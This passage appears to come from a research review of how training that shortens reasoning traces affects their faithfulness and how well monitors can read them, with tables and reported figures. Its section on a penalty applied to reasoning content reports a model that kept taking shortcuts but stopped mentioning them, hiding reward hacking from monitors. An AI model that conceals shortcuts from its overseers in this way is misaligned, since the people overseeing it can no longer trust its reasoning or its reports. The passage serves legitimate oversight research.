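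The first measure of faithfulness was how much a trace helps another model predict what the trained model will do in a similar case. If the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time without the trace and 72 per cent with it, the trace closes 30 per cent (0.12/0.40) of the gap to perfect prediction. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but some models maintained or improved it with much shorter traces.

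| Model and length pressure | Traces shorter by | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, target length | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, shorter than others | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, shorter than others | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the loss in faithfulness came from the trained models answering the same question less consistently, rather than from missing text. Inconsistent answers are harder to predict whatever the traces contain. Before training, Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on a patient's glucose level, and its traces included that reason. After training with a medium target length, its traces still included glucose as the reason, but its answers followed glucose less reliably, and faithfulness on that dataset fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. Across all settings, the change in faithfulness correlated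 much more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

Monitorability declined less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added information to the input that could bias the model, then tested whether a monitor could detect from the trace alone that this information had affected the answer. Higher scores are better. When the information was about a user's own views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its base model, even with traces up to 70 per cent shorter. When it was a misleading remark in a medical question, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but those of the three models trained for the shortest target length fell by more than 0.2. At that length, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

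The drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. Olmo3-7B with the shortest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with a fixed limit, but scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. An absolute token limit that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another, and a designer needs to compare each trained model with the version it started from.

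All three methods put pressure on the total length of the reasoning. A reward that targeted redundant steps might do less damage at the same length, because it would leave useful reasoning alone. It might also do more damage if it learned to remove statements about influences that the answer didn't need to mention. This study didn't test either possibility directly.

Shortening a model's reasoning traces can do harm that accuracy and token counts alone would not reveal. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* that compression often made models less safe, more prone to hallucination or less reliable across languages, and that the damage varied by method. They also trained a model with a method designed to preserve alignment, which cut its traces by 19.3 per cent with a much smaller loss on these measures.

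### A penalty on what the trace contains

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the model didn't take fewer of them. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

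Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

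This penalty targeted content rather than redundancy, so it bears on necessity-based credit only by analogy. Length penalties and progress rewards don't single out any topic. But a reward that penalises unneeded sentences could also discourage a model from admitting to a shortcut, because the shortcut rarely depends on the admission. A designer can test for this by running the same monitor on traces from before and after training, with a control run in which the reward ignores the trace.
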